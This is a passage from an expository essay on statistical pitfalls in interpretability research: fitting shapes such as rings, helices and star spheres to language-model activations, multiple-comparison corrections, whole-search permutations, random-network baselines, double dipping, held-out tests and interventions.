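A ribbon is a helix whose radius changes steadily with the number. It reduces to the open helix when the weights of s·cos ωv and s·sin ωv are zero. When the ribbon wins, the data therefore support the helix's line and circle, with the added finding that the circle widens or narrows along the line. A win for the line or the cubic on most two-digit numbers would have counted against the helix.

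The torus also fits the earlier account. It does best mostly for last digits, which repeat but have no upward trend that a line could fit. Its two circles can have periods of 10 and 5, both in Kantamneni and Tegmark's list. Even a smooth ring of ten digits would contain a weaker wave with period 5, as the theory based on word statistics predicts for rings in general.

However, this does not show that the ribbon fits better than the full number helix. The open helix on the list has one period, while Kantamneni and Tegmark's has four, so some of the ribbon's advantage could come from making up for the missing periods. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted their helix mainly at the token of the number itself, while Kumar and colleagues took all their measurements at the equals sign. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the radius may change because the activation is already turning towards the answer,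 but they leave that question for a separate experiment. A fairer comparison would add the four-period helix to the list, with and without a changing radius, and test the shapes at both tokens.

### Learning the curve without a list

An analyst can avoid naming candidate shapes by letting the data determine the curve. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) searches for the functions of a concept that a linear probe can best predict from the activations. The functions are splines, made of many short cubic pieces joined smoothly, so they can take almost any form. Modell applied the method to Llama 2 7B with the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, using half for fitting and half for testing. The resulting curve roughly separated the decades, and steering along it changed the release years the model gave.

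This removes the list of shapes but adds a choice about smoothness. To prevent overfitting, Modell penalises each function f by the integral of its squared second derivative, ∫ f″(z)² dz. For waves of equal height, this penalty grows with the fourth power of the frequency, so it is 10,000 times as large for a wave with period 10 as for one with period 100. Modell sets the strength of the penalty from the data, so the fit keeps a strong short wave but could lose a weak one. If someone applied the method to numbers, the penalty would favour the slow bend over the last digit, which is the reverse of Kantamneni and Tegmark's caution about slow waves.

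## How often would a search turn up the expected shape by chance?

An analyst who tries enough layers, token positions and components will eventually find almost any simple pattern. The number of tries needed depends on the pattern, and we can calculate it for a ring of weekdays.

### Seven weekdays and 384 looks

Suppose an analyst plots the centroids of the seven weekdays in two dimensions and reads off their order around the centre. Seven names can go around a circle in 7! = 5,040 ways, but turning the circle or flipping it over leaves every day with the same neighbours. With seven rotations and two directions, the number of different circular orders is

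7! / (7 × 2) = 6!/2 = 360.

Calendar order is one of the 360 possible orders, so if the names had nothing to do with the positions of the points, a plot would show it once in 360 tries on average, a p-value of 0.0028. An analyst who chose a single plot beforehand and found the days in calendar order would have good evidence that the order is real.

Now suppose the analyst searches a model with 32 layers, three token positions (the weekday, the end of the sentence, and an average over all tokens) and four pairs of components. That makes 32 × 3 × 4 = 384 looks. The expected number of chance hits is 384/360, or about 1.07. If the looks were independent, the chance of at least one hit would be

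1 − (359/360)³⁸⁴ ≈ 66%.

Finding one plot in calendar order in such a search is almost no evidence of a ring, because the same search would find one about two times in three with meaningless labels.

In practice the looks overlap, because neighbouring layers hold similar vectors. The expected number of hits stays at 1.07, but the hits cluster. If all 32 layers were identical, there would be only 12 different looks. The chance of at least one hit would drop to 3.3%, and each hit would appear in all 32 layers. A real network probably lies between these extremes, but the analyst can't work out where from the number of looks alone.

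Twelve months can go around a circle in 11!/2 = 19,958,400 orders, so the same 384 looks would produce a false ring of months only about once in 52,000 searches. The table compares the two cases, with and without allowing one pair of swapped neighbours, such as Friday before Thursday.

| | Seven weekdays | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Circular orders | 360 | 19,958,400 |
| Expected chance hits in 384 looks | 1.07 | 0.00002 |
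| Chance of at least one hit, if looks are independent | 66% | 0.002% |
| The same, forgiving one swap | 99.98% | 0.025% |

If an analyst also accepts rings with two neighbouring days swapped, seven more orders of the weekdays count as hits, and the search is almost certain to find a false ring. For months, accepting one swap barely changes the chance of a false ring. An analyst who would have accepted a near miss should count near misses as hits when estimating that chance, even if the published plot shows a perfect order.

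Calendar order also doesn't show that the shape is a ring. Days arranged in a horseshoe from Monday to Sunday would be in calendar order around the centre too. The spacing is more informative, since a wide gap between Sunday and Monday would suggest a horseshoe. The gaps in Gupta and colleagues' ring are 44 to 60 degrees, close to the 51 degrees of an even ring, which leaves no room for a wide opening.

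### Correcting for the number of looks

The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of looks. With 384 looks, each one counts as a hit only if its p-value is at most 0.05/384, or about 0.00013. This keeps the chance of any false hit at 5% or less, however much the looks overlap.

No ring of weekdays can meet that threshold. To get a p-value for one plot, the analyst scores it, rearranges the seven names in every possible way and calculates the share of arrangements that score at least as high as the real one. A score for a ring should ignore rotation and reflection, so every arrangement ties with 13 others. At least 14 of the 5,040 arrangements therefore match the real score, and the p-value can't fall below 14/5,040, or 1/360, which is 21 times the Bonferroni threshold. With this correction, a ring of weekdays can be significant only if the analyst examines at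 most 18 plots, while the limit for months is almost a million.

Other small sets of labels have the same problem. In *Swap distance minimization beyond entropy minimization in word order variation* (2024), the six possible orders of three elements form a hexagon, whose symmetries mean the p-value cannot be lower than 1/60. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) compares posts from three age groups. Three labels can be assigned in only six ways, so even the most extreme result would have had a probability of one in six.

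Holm's method is less strict than Bonferroni's and gives the same protection. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/384, the second with 0.05/383 and so on, and stops at the first failure. With weekdays, even the smallest p-value fails, because the first threshold is still Bonferroni's 0.00013. No plot would count as significant even if all 384 showed the days in calendar order.

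Corrections for the false discovery rate instead allow some false findings but limit their expected share among the findings an analyst reports. In the Benjamini–Hochberg version, the analyst again sorts the p-values and looks for the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05 × k/384. Every perfect weekday ring has the same p-value, 1/360, so the condition first holds at k = 22. The analyst therefore needs at least 22 hits to report any of them, and can then report them all.

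Hits in 22 independent tests would be overwhelming evidence, but neighbouring layers are not independent, so 22 hits among them may all be due to the same accident. If all 32 layers were identical, a ring that arose by chance would appear in every layer and pass the correction. This would happen in only 3.3% of searches, so the 5% guarantee would still hold on average, but in those searches the analyst would report 32 false rings.

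Analysts also have to decide which tests a correction should cover. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) tests whether different layers of GPT-2 and Mistral predict activity in 416 brain regions equally well. It applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across the regions, separately for each pair of layers. This suits a question about one particular pair. But a 12-layer network has 66 pairs, and if no layers differed at all, we'd expect up to three of them to show a false difference in at least one region. A reader who searches all the pairs for the most striking difference needs a correction that covers them all.

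### Repeating the whole search

A whole-search permutation avoids the problem of dividing the threshold. The analyst shuffles the seven day names, applies the same shuffle to all 384 looks, runs the entire search again and records the best score. After many shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles whose best score is at least the real best score) / (1 + number of shuffles).

The analyst has to use the same shuffle for every look to preserve the overlap between looks. If two layers are nearly identical, they will give nearly identical results after each shuffle, so the second will add little to the best score. The analyst therefore doesn't have to estimate how many independent looks there were. With seven names, the analyst can replace random shuffling with all 360 distinct arrangements, since this requires computing only 138,240 scores.

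Suppose the score records only whether the days are in calendar order. Each look shows the seven points in some order, and exactly one of the 360 arrangements of the day names puts them in calendar order. Looks with the same order share the same arrangement. If the real labels produce at least one hit, the p-value is therefore the number of different orders found in the search, divided by 360. For 384 independent looks, we expect about 236 different orders, which gives the 66% from before. For 32 identical layers, there are at most 12 orders, so the p-value is at most 3.3%.

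This makes the published weekday ring more convincing than the number of looks suggests. Gupta and colleagues found the days in calendar order at all 27 layers from 2 to 28, so searching those layers yields only one order. Their round-trip measure also didn't require choosing a pair of components. Even if each of the few remaining layers showed a different order, the p-value for a search over layers would stay below 2%.

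If a search turns up many different orders, the analyst needs a finer score than order alone. They could measure how closely the seven points match an evenly spaced ring with the days in the right places. Each of the 360 arrangements gets a best score from the 384 looks, usually from a lopsided ring that arose by accident. If the real arrangement of names scores higher than the other 359, the p-value is 1/360. The whole search counts as one test, so 1/360 is small enough without further correction.

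Few studies of language models run such a test, but some recent ones show how much a search can raise a score by chance. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) looked for a single direction separating true sentences from false ones in Qwen2.5 1.5B. The score was the chance that a random true sentence ranks above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Vicidomini randomly swapped the "true" and "false" labels within 45 pairs of sentences and repeated the analysis 200 times, including the choice of the best of 29 layers. The best layer scored 0.588 on average with shuffled labels, and 5% of the shuffled searches exceeded 0.664. With the real labels, the score was 0.938.

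On a harder set of 250 pairs, the real score was only 0.638, but it was also higher than the scores from all 200 shuffles. Chance raises the score less when there are more sentences, so a threshold from one dataset doesn't apply to another, and each analysis needs its own shuffles.

A larger search can produce quite strong matches by chance. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) compared how Mistral 7B arranges demographic groups, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats under 30, with how those groups differ in real surveys. Robbani searched 1,024 attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) for the best match. Shuffling the groups showed that the best head's correlation had to exceed a threshold between 0.34 and 0.46 to count as unusual at the 5% level. For groups defined by race and religion, the real maximum was 0.45. Someone who saw only that head would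 probably find 0.45 convincing, but it only modestly exceeds what the search produces by chance (p = 0.0155).

### The best match among many layers

Searches of this kind also affect claims about whole models. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. To measure similarity, researchers feed two models matching inputs, such as pictures and their captions. They seldom know which layers correspond, so they compare every pair of layers across the two models and report the best match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this practice can make deeper models look more alike even when they have nothing in common.

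Take two unrelated models with L₁ and L₂ layers, so that there are M = L₁ × L₂ pairs to compare. Suppose that chance similarity averages μ and that any one pair exceeds μ by t or more with a probability of at most exp(−t²/2σ²). The probability that the best pair does so is at most M times as large. Adding up over all values of t gives

E[best match] ≤ μ + Cσ√(log M),

where C is a constant and 3 is large enough. The bound holds however strongly the layers are correlated.

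The best score expected by chance grows slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of looks. For independent, normally distributed scores, the best of 30 lies about two standard deviations above the average, and the best of 384 lies about three above. Doubling the search to 768 adds only about 0.2 standard deviations. Cutting a search from 384 looks to 200 therefore lowers the expected best score very little.

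The formula gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that any inflation occurs. Gröger and colleagues show that inflation does occur in pairs of artificial models made of random numbers. The best match between the two models rose steadily as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128. Width can also inflate similarity, because some measures give unrelated models a chance score that rises with the number of dimensions per input. Larger language models are usually both deeper and wider, so either effect could look like convergence.

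Their remedy is a whole-search permutation. They shuffle which picture goes with which caption, use the same shuffle at every layer, and record the best match. The value that 5% of the shuffled searches exceed becomes the threshold τ, and they rescale the real best match T to

T_cal = max( (T − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ).

A score of 0 means the match is no better than the search would produce by chance, and 1 means a perfect match. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the best score doesn't work, because in the simulations, scores corrected that way still rose with the number of layers.

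Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 model pairs, each pairing one vision model with one language model, using 1,024 pictures paired with text. The table shows the correlation between each similarity measure and the language model's capability, before and after the correction. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of models.

| Measure | What it compares | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
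| Linear CKA | Dot products between all inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | The same, with a known bias removed | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | Positions of all inputs after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which 10 inputs lie closest to each input | 0.85 | 0.84 |

More capable language models match vision models more closely on which inputs are neighbours, and the correction barely changed that trend. The trend in overall geometry mostly disappeared, though a correlation of 0.45 remained. The match in exact distances between close neighbours didn't survive either. The correction weakened the claim that overall geometry becomes more similar as models improve, but not the evidence that the models are similar, since all 204 pairs matched better than chance on both kinds of measure. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis,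 in which models converge on shared neighbourhoods.

Later work disputes their distinction between local and global convergence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that a measure of how the whole set of inputs is connected also converges after the same kind of correction. Exact distances converged less, both between nearby inputs and between distant ones. On this account, models come to share relations between inputs more than distances, and whether those relations are local or global matters less.

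Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show a problem with the correction itself: calibrating a maximum over layers can remove a trend in global similarity. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. One plausible reason for the lost trend is that the correction assumes the worst case. If two models have one pair of layers that really match, the best score comes from that pair and owes little to chance in the others. Subtracting everything chance could have added then removes too much, especially for large models with high thresholds. A whole-search permutation is therefore a sound test of whether any similarity exists, but a less reliable measure of its size.

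### What the shuffles leave out

A whole-search permutation can repeat only recorded looks. Suppose the analyst tried nine other sets of prompts before the one in the paper, and ran all 384 looks on each. The full search had 3,840 looks and an expected 10.7 chance hits, but a permutation of the last set covers only a tenth of those looks. An analyst who judged plots by eye can't easily repeat the search hundreds of times, and nobody can reproduce all the analyses the analyst would have chosen if the data had been different.

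Even when researchers report that they chose among several shapes, their control may not account for that choice. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025), researchers compared several candidate shapes for concepts such as dates and times of day. As a control, they shuffled the labels and refitted only the shape that had fit the real labels best. The fit got worse, as expected. A control that repeated the whole search would fit every candidate shape to each shuffled dataset and keep the best one. The difference might matter for times of day, where shuffling changed the fit much less than it did for dates, and where the best shape was a circle in two cases and a semicircle in another.

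An analyst can compensate by making the shuffled search wider than the real one. For example, in *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), four attention heads that mattered for Gemma 4 31B's performance all ranked among the top 38 of 192 heads on a score for copying text. The probability of this happening by chance was 0.0013 with the cut-off of 38, which the researchers list as fixed in advance. It rose to 0.0037 when the shuffled search could pick the best of three cut-offs, and to 0.0133 when it could also pick among three kinds of score. All three probabilities are below the conventional 0.05 threshold.

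Better records would also help, and they are easy to keep when software does the searching. In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) had an AI agent propose and test 141 hypotheses about the geometry of models trained on gene activity, and logged every outcome. Of the 111 hypotheses that fell into one of nine subject areas, about 27 were positive, 21 unclear and 63 negative. That log lets a reader see that 27 is well above the five or six positives we'd expect by chance at a 5% error rate, although the hypotheses aren't independent because the agent built new ones on earlier successes.

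#### A null hypothesis that is too easy to reject

A permutation test can also be valid but reveal little of interest, depending on what the analyst shuffles. Suppose there are 20 sentences for each day of the week, 140 in all. The tests above shuffled the seven day names and left the seven centroids in place. If the analyst instead shuffled the labels of the 140 sentences, each centroid would average a mixture of all the days, and the seven centroids would move towards the same point.

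The second shuffle has so many possible outcomes that the p-value can go far below the floor of 1/360, but it tests a different hypothesis. If the score measures how well a ring predicts the activations, the real labels will score higher than shuffled ones whenever the model represents the seven days differently, whatever their arrangement. Rejecting this null shows only that the activations depend on the day, which would be true of any working language model.

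Kendiukhov's study shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. The first test for loops in the gene models shuffled each feature independently across genes, which destroys every relation between features. The real models had more loops than the shuffled data in 11 of 12 layers for one type of tissue and in all 12 for the other two. A second test kept each gene's number of neighbours but randomly changed which genes were neighbours. None of 24 comparisons with this baseline was significant. The whole project began with about 27 findings, and fewer than 15 survived the strictest comparison.

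A null can also be too hard to beat. A randomly rewired network of neighbours may contain many loops of its own, so failing to beat it doesn't prove that the loops in the real data are accidental. The analyst has to choose a null that preserves the uninteresting explanation and removes the interesting one. Robbani did this for the demographic groups by testing whether the model only reflected similarities between the words in the prompts. At one fixed attention head, the match with the surveys stayed significant after adjustment for these similarities in five of the six types of group. The match for the weakest type, race and religion, was no longer significant (p = 0.056).

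Shuffling also assumes that the labels are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. Gröger and colleagues point out that grouped data violate this assumption and need restricted shuffles. For example, if an analyst uses 20 sentence templates, any shuffle of sentence labels should swap days only within a template. Otherwise, differences between templates could be mistaken for differences between days.

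### Comparing with a network that has learned nothing

Another baseline keeps the labels but replaces the model. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis without correction for multiple comparisons found parts of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, run a similar test on neural networks with random weights, which can't have learned anything.

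They took BERT, an older language model from Google, gave it random weights and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. They then tested whether each principal component at each layer correlated with whether the review was positive. Some components correlated with sentiment at the 5% level, as expected with so many tests, and they note that a Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction would probably leave none of these correlations significant. The result from a simple probe was harder to dismiss, because the probe predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it hadn't seen in training.

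The probe's success was real, because a random network gives each word its own random vector, and those vectors still identify the words after passing through random layers. A probe can therefore learn that the vector for "terrible" tends to appear in bad reviews. Correcting for multiple comparisons won't remove this result, since the vectors do contain the information. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network has learned about sentiment.

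Méloux and colleagues then trained the same probe on the real BERT and on 100 random versions, using 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the real model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. The later layers were starting to score higher, though. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random networks. The layers that didn't may still contain the information, but this kind of probe could have found much of it even if the model had never been trained.

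In a third experiment, they predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia 160M, this time keeping the trained word embeddings and randomising only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. The random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, so most of the model's location information was already in the embeddings.

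The number of random networks limits how small the p-value can be, as the number of weekdays does. With 100 networks, it can't fall below 1/101, which would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for at most five layers. The number of weekdays is fixed, but the analyst can lower this minimum by generating more networks.

Whether a random network is the right baseline depends on the claim. The table lists what different baselines would show about a ring of weekdays.

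| Baseline | What stays the same | What a ring that beats it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled day names | The positions of the seven centroids | The arrangement follows the calendar |
| Shuffled sentence labels | The activation for each sentence | The activations depend on the day |
| Fully random network | The design of the network and the tokens | Training produced the ring |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | The word vectors | The trained layers build or sharpen the ring |
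| Randomly rotated activations | All distances and angles | Nothing, because a ring survives rotation |

A fully random network is a weak baseline for weekdays. It gives the seven names unrelated vectors that are all about equally far apart, so the days fall into calendar order about once in 360 tries, as they do with shuffled names. The baseline is more useful for concepts whose written forms overlap. In Llama 3.1, every year from 2020 to 2029 begins with the token 202, so even a random network could place those years close together, and an analyst might mistake the result for a learned timeline.

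Keeping the trained embeddings makes the test much harder, and sometimes makes it the wrong test. Karkada and colleagues showed that word statistics alone can arrange the months in a ring, so the word vectors may already contain a ring of weekdays. Random layers would probably preserve some of it, as they preserved most of the map of places. A ring at layer 2 could therefore be a real feature of the model and still fail to beat this baseline. That failure would count against a claim that the model's layers compute the ring, but an analyst who claims only that the ring exists doesn't need to beat the baseline.

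## Do held-out data and interventions protect against a shape chosen to fit?

A real shape should fit held-out data, meaning activations that played no part in any choice or fit. Analysts can also test a shape with an intervention, moving an activation along it and checking whether the model's answer changes as expected. Both tests give stronger evidence than a good plot, but they lose much of their value if the test data influenced an earlier choice.

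### What an analyst can hold out

Different kinds of held-out data test different claims.

| Held out | Claim it tests | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Some sentences | The shape isn't an accident of particular sentences | Sentences from one template are near copies of each other |
| A whole template | The shape survives new wording | The new wording may set the same task |
| One concept value, such as Thursday or a star | The shape predicts where a new value belongs | Close relatives in the training data give the position away |
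| A group of values, such as a country | The shape extends into an area without examples | A distorted map can fail even if it is real |
| A whole concept, such as months | A rule found for weekdays holds for other cycles | Both may owe their shape to the same word statistics |
| A model | The shape isn't peculiar to one network | Models trained on similar text can share accidents |

Weekdays are a poor subject for such tests, because new sentences still name the same seven days and can't provide new evidence about their order. To test the order, the analyst has to hold out days. Suppose they choose a layer and a plane using six days and then add Thursday. Six points around a circle leave six gaps, so Thursday would land in the right gap by chance about one time in six. With two days held out, the probability of chance success falls to about 1 in 30. But the remaining five days have only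 12 circular orders, so in a search of 384 plots, about 32 would show those days in calendar order by chance.

Holding out each day in turn doesn't solve the problem, because the seven tests reuse the same seven points and the p-value still can't fall below 1/360. Months are easier to test because an analyst can search with nine and hold out the other three, which would pass by chance about 1 time in 990.

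Leaving out a single day can still expose a bad fit. A flexible probe can put the centroids of the seven days on a perfect circle even if they are all equally far apart and have no order. If the analyst fits the probe to only six of them, using the smallest weights that work, the probe places the seventh at the average of the other six positions, which is across the circle's centre from where it belongs.

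### Double dipping

Holding out data at the end of an analysis doesn't help if the analyst made earlier choices with all the data. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) use the term "double dipping" for selecting what to analyse and then analysing it with the same data.

They demonstrated it with brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Using all the scans, they selected the voxels (small cubes of brain) that responded differently to any two conditions. They split the scans only after this selection, training a decoder on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The decoder identified both the kind of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. It did equally well when they replaced the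 scans with random numbers.

The selection had picked voxels that happened to behave alike in both halves. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected voxels without the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, the decoder still recognised the kind of object about 75% of the time but could no longer identify the task, so double dipping had exaggerated the object effect and produced a false task effect. The researchers also checked 134 brain-imaging papers from five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 of them. They don't think the main claims of all 57 were wrong, because the distortion can be small and a claim may rest on other results.

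Choosing a layer is much like choosing voxels. An analyst who uses all the data to pick the layer, the token position or the components, and only then splits the data for a final probe, has double dipped. A network has no scanner noise, but the words and prompts in a dataset can form patterns by chance, and a search will find them. The analyst therefore has to make every choice with the training data alone. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, did this when predicting the locations of places from the activations of Llama 2 7B and Pythia 2.8B. Barenholtz chose the layer by comparing candidates within the training data, and fixed layer 19 in advance for a harder test on whole continents.

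### A sphere of stars

Stars are better suited to held-out tests than weekdays because there are many more of them. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) studied seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used 188 objects: 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. They put each name into 25 prompts, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and took the activation at the last token in every layer. They then fitted a linear regression from the activations' leading principal components to each object's position on a sphere.

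They tested the fit by leaving each object out of the regression in turn and predicting its position from the others. In six of the seven models, the predictions explained a large share of the variance in position, with the best R² scores at 65% to 85%. The median error was as low as 12° to 21°, compared with 90° for random guessing.

Leaving objects out matters because a regression can fit noise. With p components and n objects, pure noise gives an expected R² of

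p / (n − 1)

on the data used for the fit, counting one averaged point per object. For 188 objects, that is about 0.04 with 8 components and 0.68 with 128. An analyst who used 128 components and held nothing out could therefore "explain" two-thirds of the variance with random numbers.

Leave-one-out testing removes this bias. Pure noise would then score about −0.06 with 8 components and below −2 with 128. A negative score means the predictions are worse than always guessing the average position. The main results use 8 components, so overfitting in the regression can't explain them.

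#### Choices that used the test objects

Berdnikov and Liokumovich left the test object out of the regression, but not out of the steps before it. The most important of these steps was choosing the prompts. They began with a more varied set and kept those that performed better, which asked about an object's immediate neighbours and made clear that the question was about the night sky. The objects in the later tests had therefore already influenced which prompts were used.

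This selection is very unlikely to have produced the sphere from noise alone. With eight components of pure noise, the chance of reaching an R² of even 0.2 for one coordinate is less than three in a million, even before any data are held out. But choosing prompts by performance can inflate a real score, and it narrows the claim. Berdnikov and Liokumovich also report results for 25 generic prompts, such as "X was named after". The score was close to zero in the first eight components, and in the first 32 it was weak and faded in later layers. The sphere is therefore prominent with prompts about what is nearby, but it may not be how the models represent stars in general. At the end of such a prompt, the model is also about to name a neighbour, so two stars with the same neighbours could have similar activations even if the model has no map.

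The other choices are less worrying. Berdnikov and Liokumovich computed the components from all 188 objects, but this step doesn't use the sky coordinates, and any single object has little influence on it. The highest scores come from the best layer of each model, so they are somewhat inflated, but the researchers also plotted the scores at every layer.

A more serious problem is that objects closely related to the test object stay in the training data. When Betelgeuse is left out, Orion, Rigel and the Orion Nebula remain, so a model that merely associates Betelgeuse with Orion could do well. Some objects even share a name with a constellation, such as the Andromeda Galaxy and the Carina Nebula. The median errors are also about as large as a constellation, whose typical radius is 10° to 15°. Using only eight components partly protects against this problem. A regression with eight inputs can't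 fit 88 unrelated positions, so the components must already arrange the constellations roughly as they appear in the sky.

A comparison with simpler inputs would show how much the names give away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every held-out score against a floor, which is the best score that simple inputs allow, and a ceiling, which is the best score that the full input allows. The model's share of the range between them is

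(R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Scores on held-out data can be high even without a language model. Barenholtz averaged fixed word vectors over the words in a place name and predicted the coordinates of held-out places with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Llama 2 7B reached 0.87. Much of what looks like a map in the model is already available from word associations, though the model does add to it. Until someone computes the same word-vector baseline for star names, we can't tell how much of the scores for the stars comes from the models themselves.

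#### A sphere or a flat map

A good held-out score doesn't settle which shape the activations form. A flat star chart can use declination, which works like latitude, and right ascension, which works like longitude, as its axes. Two neighbouring stars can then appear at opposite edges of the chart if right ascension jumps from 360° to 0° between them, although they stay close together on a sphere.

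Berdnikov and Liokumovich measured the squared distances between objects in the first eight components and modelled them as a weighted sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. Declination is almost identical to the sphere's vertical coordinate, so they excluded both and compared the remaining coordinates. Right ascension got a weight of zero or less, while the sphere's other two coordinates got clearly positive weights, which is good evidence against the flat chart.

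It is weaker evidence for a sphere in particular, because right ascension also wraps around on a cylinder. Objects near the celestial poles would be close together on a sphere but spread out around a cylinder. If the objects were spread evenly over the sky, each of the cylinder's two wrapped coordinates would have a correlation of 0.96 with the corresponding coordinate of the sphere, so a researcher who didn't test the cylinder could easily mistake it for a sphere. Constellations near the poles, such as Ursa Minor and Octans, would give the clearest test.

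#### Holding out part of the sky

The same problem came up earlier with maps of the Earth. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from language models' activations for place names. They realised that a model might store only which country a place is in. A probe could then learn each country's position from the training labels and produce a convincing map that the model doesn't contain.

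Gurnee and Tegmark held out one country at a time when training their probes. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing gives 0.5. For Llama 2 70B, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was missing from the probe's training data. The probes tended to put missing countries in the right direction but not at the right spot, and Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned a map.

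Barenholtz used the same places but held out whole continents. Linear probes on the two language models and all the word vectors did worse than guessing the missing continent's average location, although their R² had been 0.48 to 0.89 on random splits. A high score on a random split is therefore little evidence of how well a probe will do in regions it wasn't trained on. Failing this test doesn't prove that a model has no map, because the probe has to extrapolate a long way and a map can be real but distorted.

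A stricter test of the sky sphere would remove every star, constellation and nebula in one region. The region would have to be large, because if its radius were 30°, half of the objects in an even scatter would lie within 9° of its edge, and a probe could look accurate by placing each object beside its nearest remaining neighbour. With a radius of 60°, which covers a quarter of the sky, the typical distance to the edge would be about 19°, and errors clearly below that would be hard to explain without a sphere.

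The researchers could hold out a quarter of the sky and three of the seven models. They could use the rest to choose the prompts, the number of components and the relative depth of the layer, then test the held-out quarter in the held-out models with newly written prompts. Prompts about neighbours would test the narrow claim, and generic prompts would test the broader one.

Even a perfect result wouldn't show that the models use the sphere. When asked directly, the reasoning models in the study gave the coordinates of most stars and other non-constellation objects to within 1°, far more accurately than the sphere places them. One of these models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, was within 1° for over 70% of the objects, although its sphere was by far the hardest to read.

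### Testing a shape on the model's answers

Interventions can show whether a model uses a shape, and they are independent of the search for that shape if the analyst didn't use the model's answers in the search. Engels and colleagues met this condition in their weekday and month problems by fitting their circular probe at the starting day or month using only the labels. For a prompt such as "Two days from Monday is", they then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with the average over all prompts. If the model uses the circle, moving Monday to Thursday should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday.

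They made 294 such edits for weekdays and 1,584 for months, in both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In early layers, the edits shifted the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation did, especially for weekdays. When they also moved Mistral's activation to points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle. This is good evidence that the plane of the circle encodes the day.

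Editing the circle also usually worked better than swapping the first five principal components, but that comparison is less informative. Engels and colleagues replaced the rest of the activation with its average when they edited the circle, but left it in place when they swapped the components. Information about the original day could therefore interfere with the swap but not with the circle edit, which may explain some of the circle's advantage.

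#### A circle that the model doesn't compute with

An edit at the word "Monday" changes which day the model reads, but it doesn't show how the model then does the addition. Feucht and colleagues therefore examined the addition itself, which Llama 3.1 8B does in base 10. The ring of weekdays was present at the weekday token throughout the network. At the last token, where the addition takes place, they couldn't reliably find a ring until layers 22 to 25, although the answer had begun to emerge by layer 18.

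The model's mistakes also suggest that it does not rotate a ring. If it did, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. But Llama solved every month problem whose answer fell within the same year, and only 55% of those where the count ran past December. Feucht and colleagues also copied activations from month problems into addition prompts. Even for month problems that Llama got wrong, such as twenty months after October, this made it output the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month.

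They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. Switching these off cut the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that part of the layer cut it only to 86%. A later paper, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), reports a result consistent with this account. Training Llama on the same month problems sharpened its base-10 features, even when the training didn't target the geometry.

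The two sets of results are compatible. The model uses information in the ring about which day or month the prompt names, and Engels and colleagues changed that information. Their edits don't show that the model answers by moving around the ring.

#### Interventions have their own forking paths

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find the directions to edit. This method adjusts a small set of directions until swapping the activations along them between two prompts makes the model give the intended answer. Because the search uses the intended answers, success on the training prompts is not independent evidence.

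The researchers therefore trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested on 512 others, where the swaps for weekday answers worked 98% of the time. But all the weekday pairs came from the roughly 70 prompts that the model answered correctly, so nearly every prompt in the test pairs had also appeared in training. The test covers new combinations of familiar prompts, not new days or wording. The researchers also chose the number of directions by its score on the test pairs. The largest number usually scored best, so this probably raised the scores only slightly. The evidence for the 28 neurons is broader, because they also mattered for rephrased questions.

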